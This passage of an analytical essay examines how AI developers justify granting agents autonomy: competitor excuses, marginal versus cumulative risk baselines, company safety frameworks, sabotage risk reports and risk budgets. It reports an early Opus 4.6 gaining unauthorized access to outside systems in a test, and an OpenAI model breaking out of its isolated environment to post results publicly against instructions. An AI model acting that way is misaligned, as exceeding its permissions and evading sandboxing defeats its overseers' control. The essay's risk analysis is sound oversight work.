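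When one party in a market holds back, others usually make up only part of the difference. Venkatesh explains that under a carbon trading scheme, a household that cuts its emissions frees permits that firms can buy, so total emissions fall by less than the household's cut. If a developer withholds a feature and 70% of the people who wanted it get it from a rival, the developer has still prevented 30% of the use. A grant of autonomy that would add 1,000 expected deaths if no rival offered the same thing would then add 300, assuming the rival's version is equally dangerous.

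"They would do it anyway" can also describe two different situations. Only one chemist can take George's job, so the other chemist would take it only if George refused. But two AI companies can both give their agents internet access. If the rival will do so regardless, a developer that does the same adds a second system with access instead of replacing the rival's. The excuse then works only if a second dangerous system adds no danger once the first exists.

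### Whether someone who changes nothing does wrong

Sometimes refusing to take the step would change nothing. Chappell sees no reason for futile gestures of cooperation and holds that, in such cases, the people who were determined to cause the harm are at fault.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives a legal example that counts against excusing a step because a competitor would take it anyway. A worker spends his career at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each company can truthfully say that protecting him at its mine would not have saved him. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every company liable. They may have practical reasons for this, such as compensating victims, so the example does not prove that each company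 acted wrongly. But if the excuse worked for one company, it would work for all five, and nobody would be responsible for a death that the companies could easily have prevented together.

Chappell could fairly reply that he was describing one person among others who won't change their minds. The mining companies differ because each may be using the other four as its excuse. If every company would protect its workers once it found that the others did, each company's excuse is true only because the others rely on it too. AI developers who all say that their competitors leave them no choice may be in the same position.

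Bernard Williams, who invented George, rejected the idea that only outcomes count. He thought it also matters that George himself would be doing work he opposes. On this view, a developer that believes a feature is reckless has some reason not to build it, even if the feature will exist anyway. But that reason is hard to weigh against a benefit to other people, and George's refusal looks self-indulgent if it would lead to more deaths.

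### What a baseline leaves out

Companies usually discuss competitors in terms of marginal risk, so their conclusions depend on the baseline they choose. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 position paper, distinguishes a pre-AI baseline, which leaves out modern AI systems (for example, by assuming only the technology of 2023), from a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. Its review of company policies found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

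Consider ten successive models, each of which adds one percentage point to the risk left by the last.

| Model | Rise over the current baseline | Rise over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 point | 1 point |
| Third | 1 point | 3 points |
| Tenth | 1 point | 10 points |

A rule against adding more than two points would stop the third model if the developer measured from the original baseline, but would allow all ten if it measured from the current one. All ten would also pass if five companies took turns and released two models each, since no company would add more than two points. Smaller updates would lower the reported figures further, as they do when one developer divides its own grants.

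A dangerous system can have a marginal risk of zero when measured against a post-AI baseline. Suppose two companies each sell an agent that would add ten points of risk if it were the only one on the market, and that having both is no worse than having one. Each agent adds nothing to a baseline that includes the other, so both companies can report zero marginal risk while the public faces ten points of risk. The risk goes away only if both companies withdraw their agents.

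Measuring from the original baseline can also mislead. The developer of the tenth model would report ten points, although cancelling that model would prevent only one. To decide about a release, a developer needs to compare the model with existing systems and see what the release would change. Without that comparison, the developer might restrict a model for giving out information that anyone can find with a search engine. But the developer also needs to know the total since the original baseline, because ten points may be intolerable even if no single company added them all.

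The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the industry's difficulty in choosing between a fixed and a marginal standard for risk. The Forum's members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A standard fixed at one date is clear and consistent, but it could put a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors use weaker safeguards. It also doesn't account for changes in the world unrelated to AI. A marginal standard can adjust to such changes, but it allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which many small increases in risk compound. It also means that one irresponsible release can shift the baseline for every developer.

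The Forum left the choice open. As one approach, it suggested that developers keep their safeguards at least as strict as the current industry standard and share enough information for others to do the same. This would stop a company's safeguards from becoming weaker than its peers', but it would not prevent risk creep if the peers were relaxing theirs too.

European transport regulators avoid this problem by applying a principle, cited by Williams and colleagues, that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Comparing systems this way can keep the standard the same or raise it, but not lower it. Williams and colleagues remark that an airline would struggle to persuade a regulator that it could cut its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

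### What company policies allow

Thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six compared risk with competitors' models in some way. Anthropic and OpenAI explicitly stated in their policies that they might lower their safeguards if a competitor with a similarly capable model had weaker ones. Google DeepMind stated that it might adjust its security levels if a model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

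Microsoft and Amazon assessed what a model added to the tools people could already get, which might include other companies' models. Meta treated a model as reaching its critical risk threshold only if a given catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. Under a literal reading of Meta's test, neither of the interchangeable agents in the example above would reach the threshold.

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would have to meet four conditions before relaxing a requirement:

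- rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed;
- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

The second condition is the important one, and it depends on what "meaningfully" means. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Without a number, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI has met its own condition. In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company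 was rewriting the whole framework.

Anthropic's policy has changed more. The original 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. By May 2025, the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". This is close to the no-difference argument, although Anthropic also promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to reduce it.

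Version 3.0 replaced that policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. One executive's reason was that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July, keeps this approach. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company won't commit to following alone. In an appendix, Anthropic promises that if it has a significant lead in developing highly capable models, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level of capability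 can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and will delay development until it does.

The appendix contains no firm promise for a close race against careless competitors, which is where a developer is most likely to use the excuse that a competitor would take the same step. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too. It also sets itself extra requirements if it uses marginal risk to justify going ahead when the industry's total risk is high. The company must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the risk report.

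These rules make the excuse harder to use quietly, but they leave its main premise untested. Anthropic already includes that premise in its definition of a marginal risk analysis, in which the company argues that its own risks are relatively lower in light of the risks "unavoidably" posed by other AI systems. Whether those risks are unavoidable depends partly on what Anthropic does.

### Why the total rarely stays the same

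A company that lowers its safeguards to match a competitor's has to assess the competitor's capabilities and safeguards, and the effect on total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably assess any of these. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had not yet determined whether its own model had crossed the relevant capability threshold. Assessing a competitor's model is harder, because the competitor may keep some safeguards secret and its published results may not be comparable.

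Even with perfect information, total risk would stay the same only under strict conditions. Suppose a terrorist wants help with a biological weapon. A second unguarded model makes no difference if he already knows about the first, can easily switch to it and gains nothing from using both together. But he may know only the more famous model, or find that each is good at a different part of the task.

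The excuse is even less likely to apply to accidents. If a model sometimes gives dangerous health advice, more people will receive such advice when a second company stops filtering it, whatever the first company does. Similarly, if each of two systems independently has a 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%. The second system adds 0.99 percentage points, almost as much as it would add if the first did not exist. A laboratory with a 1% chance of causing a pandemic would not be excused because another laboratory was equally careless.

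Defenders of marginal risk can reply that one more developer adds less risk when the total is already very high. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first such system determines the outcome, with a 90% chance of disaster.

| Developers | Chance of disaster | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|
| One | 72% | 72 points |
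| Two | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| Three | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

The third developer adds far less than a third of the total. But it can use this argument only if it believes that its competitors already have an 86% chance of killing everyone, which would be a strong reason to try to stop them. Even then, it would add almost three percentage points. The calculation also leaves out that three developers may find it harder than two to agree to stop.

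Standards can fall even when each company assesses its own change correctly. Williams and colleagues describe a sudden decline, in which one company abandons a safeguard and the rest follow to avoid a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the developer it follows limits this decline only slightly. If five companies each block 95% of dangerous requests and one drops to 60%, the other four could drop to 61% and still keep such a promise. Only OpenAI's condition about overall risk would limit a drop that large.

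A gradual decline is harder to notice. If each of five companies relaxes one safeguard a year, and each change adds 0.2 points of risk, the total rises by five points in five years. Yet each company can defend each of its changes as small. Williams and colleagues think this outcome is plausible unless a regulator or another body tracks the total.

### Whether rivals decide independently

The excuse that a competitor would take the same step usually fails if the competitor's plans are fixed, though it is often stated as if they were. Suppose a developer's grant of autonomy to an AI adds 1,000 expected deaths, and a competitor may make an equally dangerous grant whose risk adds to the first. If the developer's decision doesn't affect the competitor's, the developer's grant still adds 1,000 expected deaths. Otherwise, the harm of the decision also depends on how it changes the competitor's behavior.

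| How the rival reacts | Chance that the rival makes its grant if the developer goes ahead | Chance if the developer refuses | Expected deaths added by going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| It steps in only if the developer refuses | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| It is more likely to act if the developer refuses | 60% | 90% | 700 |
| It ignores the developer | 90% | 90% | 1,000 |
| It tends to follow the developer | 90% | 60% | 1,300 |

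In the last row, going ahead causes 1,000 expected deaths directly and another 300 by raising the chance of the rival's grant by 30 percentage points. The expected total is 600 deaths if the developer refuses and 1,900 if it goes ahead. A rival whose decision doesn't depend on the developer's gives the developer no excuse, unless the second grant adds no danger. The excuse holds fully only in the first row, where the rival takes the developer's place as the other chemist would take George's.

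The companies' policies are evidence that they react to one another. OpenAI's clause allows it to relax safeguards after a competitor does, and Anthropic's appendix commits it to matching careful competitors. If Anthropic lowers a safeguard, it may therefore help satisfy one of OpenAI's conditions for lowering the same safeguard, whereas if Anthropic keeps the safeguard and can show that it works, it removes one of OpenAI's possible reasons for relaxing. A company that writes a clause like this can't consistently assume that its competitors' decisions are independent of its own.

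Competitors also hold back more often than the excuse suggests. On November 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company was pacing its development, including by pausing some internal training and holding back its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his company had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The timing does not show that either company was responding to the other, and a company that pauses new models can still give existing ones more autonomy. But anyone who was certain of either company's next release would have been wrong.

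Even a competitor that is certain to take the same step may take it later. The delay matters if harm accumulates over time or if people use the time to prepare. If a feature adds 1,000 expected deaths for every year it is in use, and no competitor can offer it for six months, withholding it until then prevents 500 expected deaths.

### The case for staying in the race

Developers can say that their presence makes the outcome safer, which is a better argument than that their own contribution is small. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when many actors can build powerful AI, the size of the risk depends heavily on how they build it.

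A careful company could well increase the total risk by leaving the market. If its systems add 0.2 points of risk, and careless competitors would add an extra 0.5 points by taking over its customers, the total rises by 0.3 points when it leaves. Venkatesh describes the same pressure in the clothing industry, where a manufacturer that improves conditions for its workers may lose orders to a harsher one.

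This argument supports staying in business, but a developer needs a separate reason for each grant of autonomy, because refusing one feature rarely means leaving the industry. The case for staying also gets weaker each time the company copies a competitor's practices. If its own contribution rises from 0.2 to 0.5 points because it has weakened its safeguards to match its competitors', its customers would be no less safe with a competitor. Every company can also believe that it is the careful one, and Williams and colleagues warn that companies may overrate their own safeguards and underrate their competitors'.

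According to Semafor, the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulatory input. If so, developers share a problem that rules covering all of them could solve. Venkatesh likewise suspects that the answer to pre-emption may be political. A developer that would accept such rules can already say which grants of autonomy it would withhold if its competitors did the same, and what evidence of their restraint it would accept. Anthropic's appendix does some of this, though the company admits it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply.

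## When a developer can accurately call its step negligible

Since 2025, Anthropic has rated the risk that its models' own actions will contribute to a catastrophe. Giving models more autonomy could raise this risk, so the ratings show how much a large developer has been willing to claim about it, and on what evidence.

### Four ratings in words

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed Claude Opus 4 and its safeguards as they stood in summer 2025. It concluded that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophes. (A model is misaligned if it pursues goals its developer did not intend.) Bowman, Wagner and colleagues were moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without being caught. They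 did not think this was enough by itself, so they also examined the most likely routes to sabotage one by one. They called the document a risk report because they were describing the risk as they saw it, rather than arguing that it met a level fixed in advance.

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible" in its *Sabotage Risk Report*. The company argued that its experience with earlier models gave little reason to expect dangerous goals, that its tests had found none, and that the model was too unreliable on complex tasks to have undermined those tests. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, as very low but higher than for previous models. Three days later, the company corrected its account of the evidence to say that its testers had attacked one key component of the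 monitoring system, not the whole system.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) focuses on Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic thought its arguments supported "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain of them.

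| Published | What Anthropic assessed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4, as of summer 2025 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2, as of July 15 | Low |

None of these ratings is a number, although Anthropic (2026) had announced in February that its new risk reports would "quantify" risk. In April, the company acknowledged that the risk had risen but still called it very low. A developer could grant autonomy many times, raising the risk slightly each time, before "very low" stopped being a fair description. The change in August does not measure the effect of any grant either, because it partly reflects what Anthropic had learned about its own uncertainty.

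In August, Anthropic defined the risk as the total catastrophic harm to expect from its models' misaligned behavior after safeguards have done their work. The company divided this into harm from known misalignment, from severe unknown misalignment that appears across many situations, and from severe unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each kind, the calculation is

expected harm = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

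This is the right quantity to estimate, but Anthropic described its terms in words instead of numbers. It judged, for example, that catastrophic harm from known misalignment was "likely to be mitigated". That could mean that safeguards would prevent 95% of the harm or only 60%, which would leave eight times as much. Mowshowitz accepts the formula but writes that he does not know how anyone would add up the terms.

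### What the ratings cover

Anthropic decides when to write a new assessment based mainly on its models' capabilities. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Under the policy it adopted in February 2026, it reports on all its deployed models together and can publish updates on individual models between reports. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model.

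This practice assumes that if the most capable model is safe enough, weaker ones are too. That is reasonable when the models are similar and developers use them in similar ways. But it does not account for differences in permissions, because a weaker model with internet access and credentials may be more dangerous than a stronger one without them. Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026 and for most Claude apps in October. Neither change required a new model, and both came after July 15, when the August report's coverage ends.

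The ratings depend on how Anthropic uses its models, because its arguments cite monitoring, isolation and human review as well as the models' behavior. A company could assess a new permission by checking which of the arguments it affects. In the August report, Anthropic argues separately about threats it could reverse and threats it could not. A permission that let a model copy itself to outside computers would move some harm from the first category to the second, even if the model stayed the same. Mowshowitz notes that several other claims depend on the claim that the models are bad at hiding what they do. A permission that removed some monitoring would weaken the support this claim gives the others.

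A risk rating for the whole system could settle whether the risk from a single permission is negligible, but only if the rating includes a number, because "very low" sets no upper limit. A permission cannot add more risk than the system has in total once that permission is in force. If a developer could show that the probability of a catastrophe was at most 0.001% with every permission turned on, no single permission could add more than 0.001 percentage points. For a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people, that limit is 100 expected deaths.

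### What outside reviewers endorsed

METR reviewed the pilot report and the one on Opus 4.6. It agreed with both overall ratings but raised doubts about parts of the argument each time. For the second review, METR (2026) saw an unredacted version of Anthropic's report and used its own measurements of how long a task the model could complete. It was confident partly because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

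Anthropic later found an incident that METR could not have known about. During a hacking test in January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorized access to an outside organization's real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed the records of that test. It found the incident in August after coming across those records while gathering material to share with METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan flagged, and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

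The January incident happened in a test, so it does not contradict what METR wrote about public use. But the model had already broken into a real system when Anthropic and METR rated its risk, and neither of them knew. A developer that cites a record without incidents should say how hard it has looked for them.

METR was more critical of another part of the reports, on the risk that AI systems will speed up research dangerously. In the February *Risk Report*, Anthropic rated this risk very low for Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR found significant problems with the argument's rigor and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. For the August report, METR had access to extensive confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 had been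 low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

These two findings are compatible, since an early warning should come well before the danger. But even with nearly four months of hindsight, METR could only call the crossing plausible. A developer deciding this week whether to grant autonomy is unlikely to know more precisely how close it is to such a threshold.

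Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave the August report's section on misaligned behavior a lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the company's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing. A heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* sums up METR's position as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low.

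A reviewer can agree that a system is safe without accepting the developer's reasons. For example, it might think that today's models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That reason gets weaker as models improve, and the developer then needs the arguments that the reviewer doubted. The reviewer's agreement about the current system is therefore a poor basis for calling the next grant of autonomy negligible.

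### One decision about access

OpenAI came closer to assessing a single grant of autonomy when it explained why it had restored employees' access to its long-running model. It had paused access after incidents in which the model worked around restrictions. In one, OpenAI told the model to post an experiment's results only on Slack, an office messaging service. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its isolated environment, found one, and published the results on a public website.

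Before restoring access, OpenAI trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions and added the monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored access only for limited internal use, and several weeks later it had not seen the model get around the safeguards in any serious way.

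OpenAI identified the model, described the change in access and tested the new safeguards on real failures, but it did not publish the share of bad actions that the safeguards caught. It acknowledged that the model did not always repeat the same bad action in a replay. Testing on known problems also reveals little about new ones.

One of the low-severity cases was a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine, but it timed out before it ran. The time-out was luck, so an estimate of expected harm should include the harm the command could have done if it had run.

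Whether restoring access increased the risk depends on the comparison. The restored version was probably safer than the original, which had weaker safeguards, but riskier than keeping the model switched off. OpenAI argued that the safeguards justified limited access, not that the added risk was negligible, which would be harder to defend.

### What an accurate claim must state

Before calling a grant of autonomy negligible, a developer has to specify the models, permissions, number of agents and length of time it covers. Suppose a permission adds a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe in each session where an agent uses it. If 30,000 agents each run one such session a day, they run about 11 million a year, and the permission adds about 1.1 percentage points to the yearly risk. The developer could accurately call the risk of one session tiny, but its approval covers all 11 million sessions.

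The claim that a step is negligible also needs a baseline. For a decision about one grant of autonomy, the baseline should be the same system at the same time without that grant. The developer also has to report the cumulative risk from a fixed starting point, because the first comparison leaves out the risk added by earlier grants.

The developer then needs a tolerance, a limit on the risk that the whole series may add. It should set this limit before it knows which grants will depend on it, and should say who chose it. Anthropic's pilot report had no such limit, so it could describe the risk but not claim that the risk was low enough.

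When the developer is uncertain, it should use the upper end of its risk estimate, because the lower end may be zero for every permission even when the permissions cannot all be harmless. It should also estimate the risk with all existing permissions in force, along with any likely to follow, because a permission that is safe alone may be dangerous in combination with others.

These requirements fit together in a simple test. Let *T* be the tolerance for the series, *C* a cautious estimate of the risk added so far, and *d* a cautious estimate of what the new grant would add to the existing permissions. A developer can accurately call the grant negligible if

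*d* ≤ *T*/100 and *C* + *d* ≤ *T*.

One hundredth is an arbitrary threshold, but the developer needs some figure to define "negligible". If it checked only the first condition, it could approve any number of grants, each adding a hundredth of the tolerance. The second condition stops it after a hundred grants of that size. The same permission can therefore be negligible as grant 5 but not as grant 95. Similarly, a lift with a 1,000-kilogram limit has room for a 10-kilogram bag when it is half full, but not when it already holds 995 kilograms.

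### Two invented grants

Suppose a developer decides that its grants of autonomy may together add at most 0.01 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe this year. For a catastrophe that kills 10 million people, that is 1,000 expected deaths. This example leaves aside whether a company should choose such a limit for the public. The developer cautiously estimates that its grants so far have added 0.004 points, and it wants to call two more grants negligible. Each can count as negligible only if it adds at most 0.0001 points.

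| | Rerunning failed tests | Running for twelve hours instead of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | All agents that test software, for a year | All agents that release software, for a year |
| Baseline | The same agents, asking before each rerun | The same agents, stopping after eight hours |
| Cumulative risk so far | 0.004 points | 0.004 points |
| Tolerance for the series | 0.01 points | 0.01 points |
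| Estimated added risk | 0 to 0.00001 points | 0 to 0.02 points |
| Interactions | Tested with all other permissions on | Tested without the agents' credentials |

The first grant lets agents rerun failed software tests without asking. The agents work on machines that have no network connection, hold no secrets and return to a clean state after each run, so an agent would have to break out before it could contribute to a catastrophe. Skilled testers try to break out with every other permission turned on. The developer then estimates at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a breakout during the year, and at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that a breakout would lead to catastrophe. Together, these give a risk of at most 1 in 10 million, or 0.00001 percentage points. That covers the entire risk from these machines, so the permission to rerun tests cannot add more.

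The developer can accurately call this grant negligible. The weakest part of the claim is the 1 in 10,000 estimate, a judgment that no test can confirm. But even if the true figure were ten times higher, the grant would only just reach the limit for being negligible. The developer should still say that the added risk may be as high as one expected death, and that the time the permission saves is worth that risk.

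The second grant lets agents that already have internet access and can release software run unattended for twelve hours instead of eight. The developer ran 2,000 twelve-hour trial sessions without a serious incident, but it had removed the agents' release credentials for safety. The trial therefore did not test twelve-hour runs by agents that could release software, the combination most likely to cause trouble.

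The sample of 2,000 sessions was also too small. If 0.15% of such sessions led to a serious incident, the developer would have about a 5% chance of seeing none in the sample. With 5,000 agents running every night, that rate would mean seven or eight serious incidents a night. Few, if any, would be catastrophic, but the developer's experts disagree about how many might be, and their highest estimate is more than three times the 0.006 points that remain.

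The developer can't support this claim, although the grant may turn out to be harmless. It can accurately say that it has found no sign of added risk and does not know how much risk the grant adds. It could repeat the trial in a realistic copy of the system with dummy credentials, or start with fifty agents and watch them closely. If it wants to go ahead anyway, it has to justify the grant by its benefits and ask for a higher risk tolerance.

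### Individually minor actions in environmental law

US environmental regulators once wrote a rule for this kind of problem. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. In 1978, the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, told agencies to consider an action's effects when added to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, regardless of who took them. The Council noted that serious effects could come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions". It also said that an agency could not make an action insignificant by breaking it into small parts.

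An AI developer under a similar rule would have to count its rivals' grants of autonomy as well as its own, and it would gain nothing by splitting a large grant into small ones.

The rule is no longer a national regulation. The Council removed the definition of cumulative effects in 2020 and restored it in 2022. In February 2025 it moved to repeal all its regulations under the Act, saying it lacked the authority to issue binding ones. The repeal took effect that April, and the Council confirmed it in January 2026. The Act still requires agencies to consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of a proposed action, but each agency now uses its own procedures to determine them.

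The Supreme Court has also narrowed what agencies must study. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), it held that the agency approving a railway in Utah did not have to assess the effects of separate oil drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. The ruling concerned what one statute requires and how far judges should defer to agencies. It did not decide whether small effects can add up, so a developer can't cite it as evidence that they don't.

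Even at its strictest, the rule governed only what agencies had to study. An agency could find that a series of small actions would do serious damage and approve the next one anyway. A developer that added up the risk from its grants of autonomy but set no limit on the total could do the same.

### A budget for the whole series

A developer that changes several permissions a week could not assess each change this way. Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long, and METR published its reviews two to three months later. Attempting something similar for every small change would probably delay useful features and exhaust the reviewers needed for dangerous changes.

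But the developer only needs to assess the full series once, and can then count each new step against the tolerance. Environmental agencies have long handled routine work similarly. Under the old rules, they could exempt whole categories of action after finding that these had no significant effect, individually or cumulatively. A developer could likewise assess a category such as "reading files on isolated machines" once, then subtract a small fixed amount from the tolerance for each new grant in that category.

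Suppose the budget is 0.01 points for 100 grants, and 90 of them belong to routine categories that use 0.00002 points each. The routine grants use 0.0018 points, which leaves 0.0082 for the other ten, or an average of 0.00082 each. Reviewers can give most of their time to those ten. Splitting a permission into ten parts would not reduce the total points it uses if the developer sets the amount by what the agents can do afterwards, not by the number of decisions.

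Adding up charges can still miss dangerous combinations, so the developer would also have to test all the permissions together periodically. If a test suggested that the grants so far had added 0.007 points instead of the 0.004 in the accounts, the developer would have to correct the accounts and might have to withdraw a permission. The developer would also have to repeat the test for a more capable model, because it could do more with every permission already granted. The accounts also have to include access that nobody meant to grant. One section of Anthropic's August report concerns unrestricted agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources.

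A more serious difficulty is that no developer can measure a risk of 0.00002 points, so a budget in these units could make guesses look precise. The developer could instead limit things it can measure, such as the number of agents that have both internet access and credentials, the number of alerts that nobody reads, or the hours staff would need to take back control. These are imperfect substitutes for the risk of catastrophe, but a limit of 200 agents with both permissions is easy to check, and adding a 201st would exceed it however small the change looked.

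The developer also has to keep to the limit once it becomes inconvenient. Mowshowitz expects that if a leading company's model crosses one of its risk thresholds in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. He accepts that companies should be able to relax a rule on good evidence, but thinks they should need much stronger reasons than they do now, especially when a decision is pending. Anthropic's August report included revised thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons. A revision may well be an improvement, but a developer that raises its budget whenever the next grant would exceed it is again judging grants one at a time. The developer could make increases harder by requiring an outside body to approve them, and by requiring each request to cover the whole series of grants from its original starting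 point.
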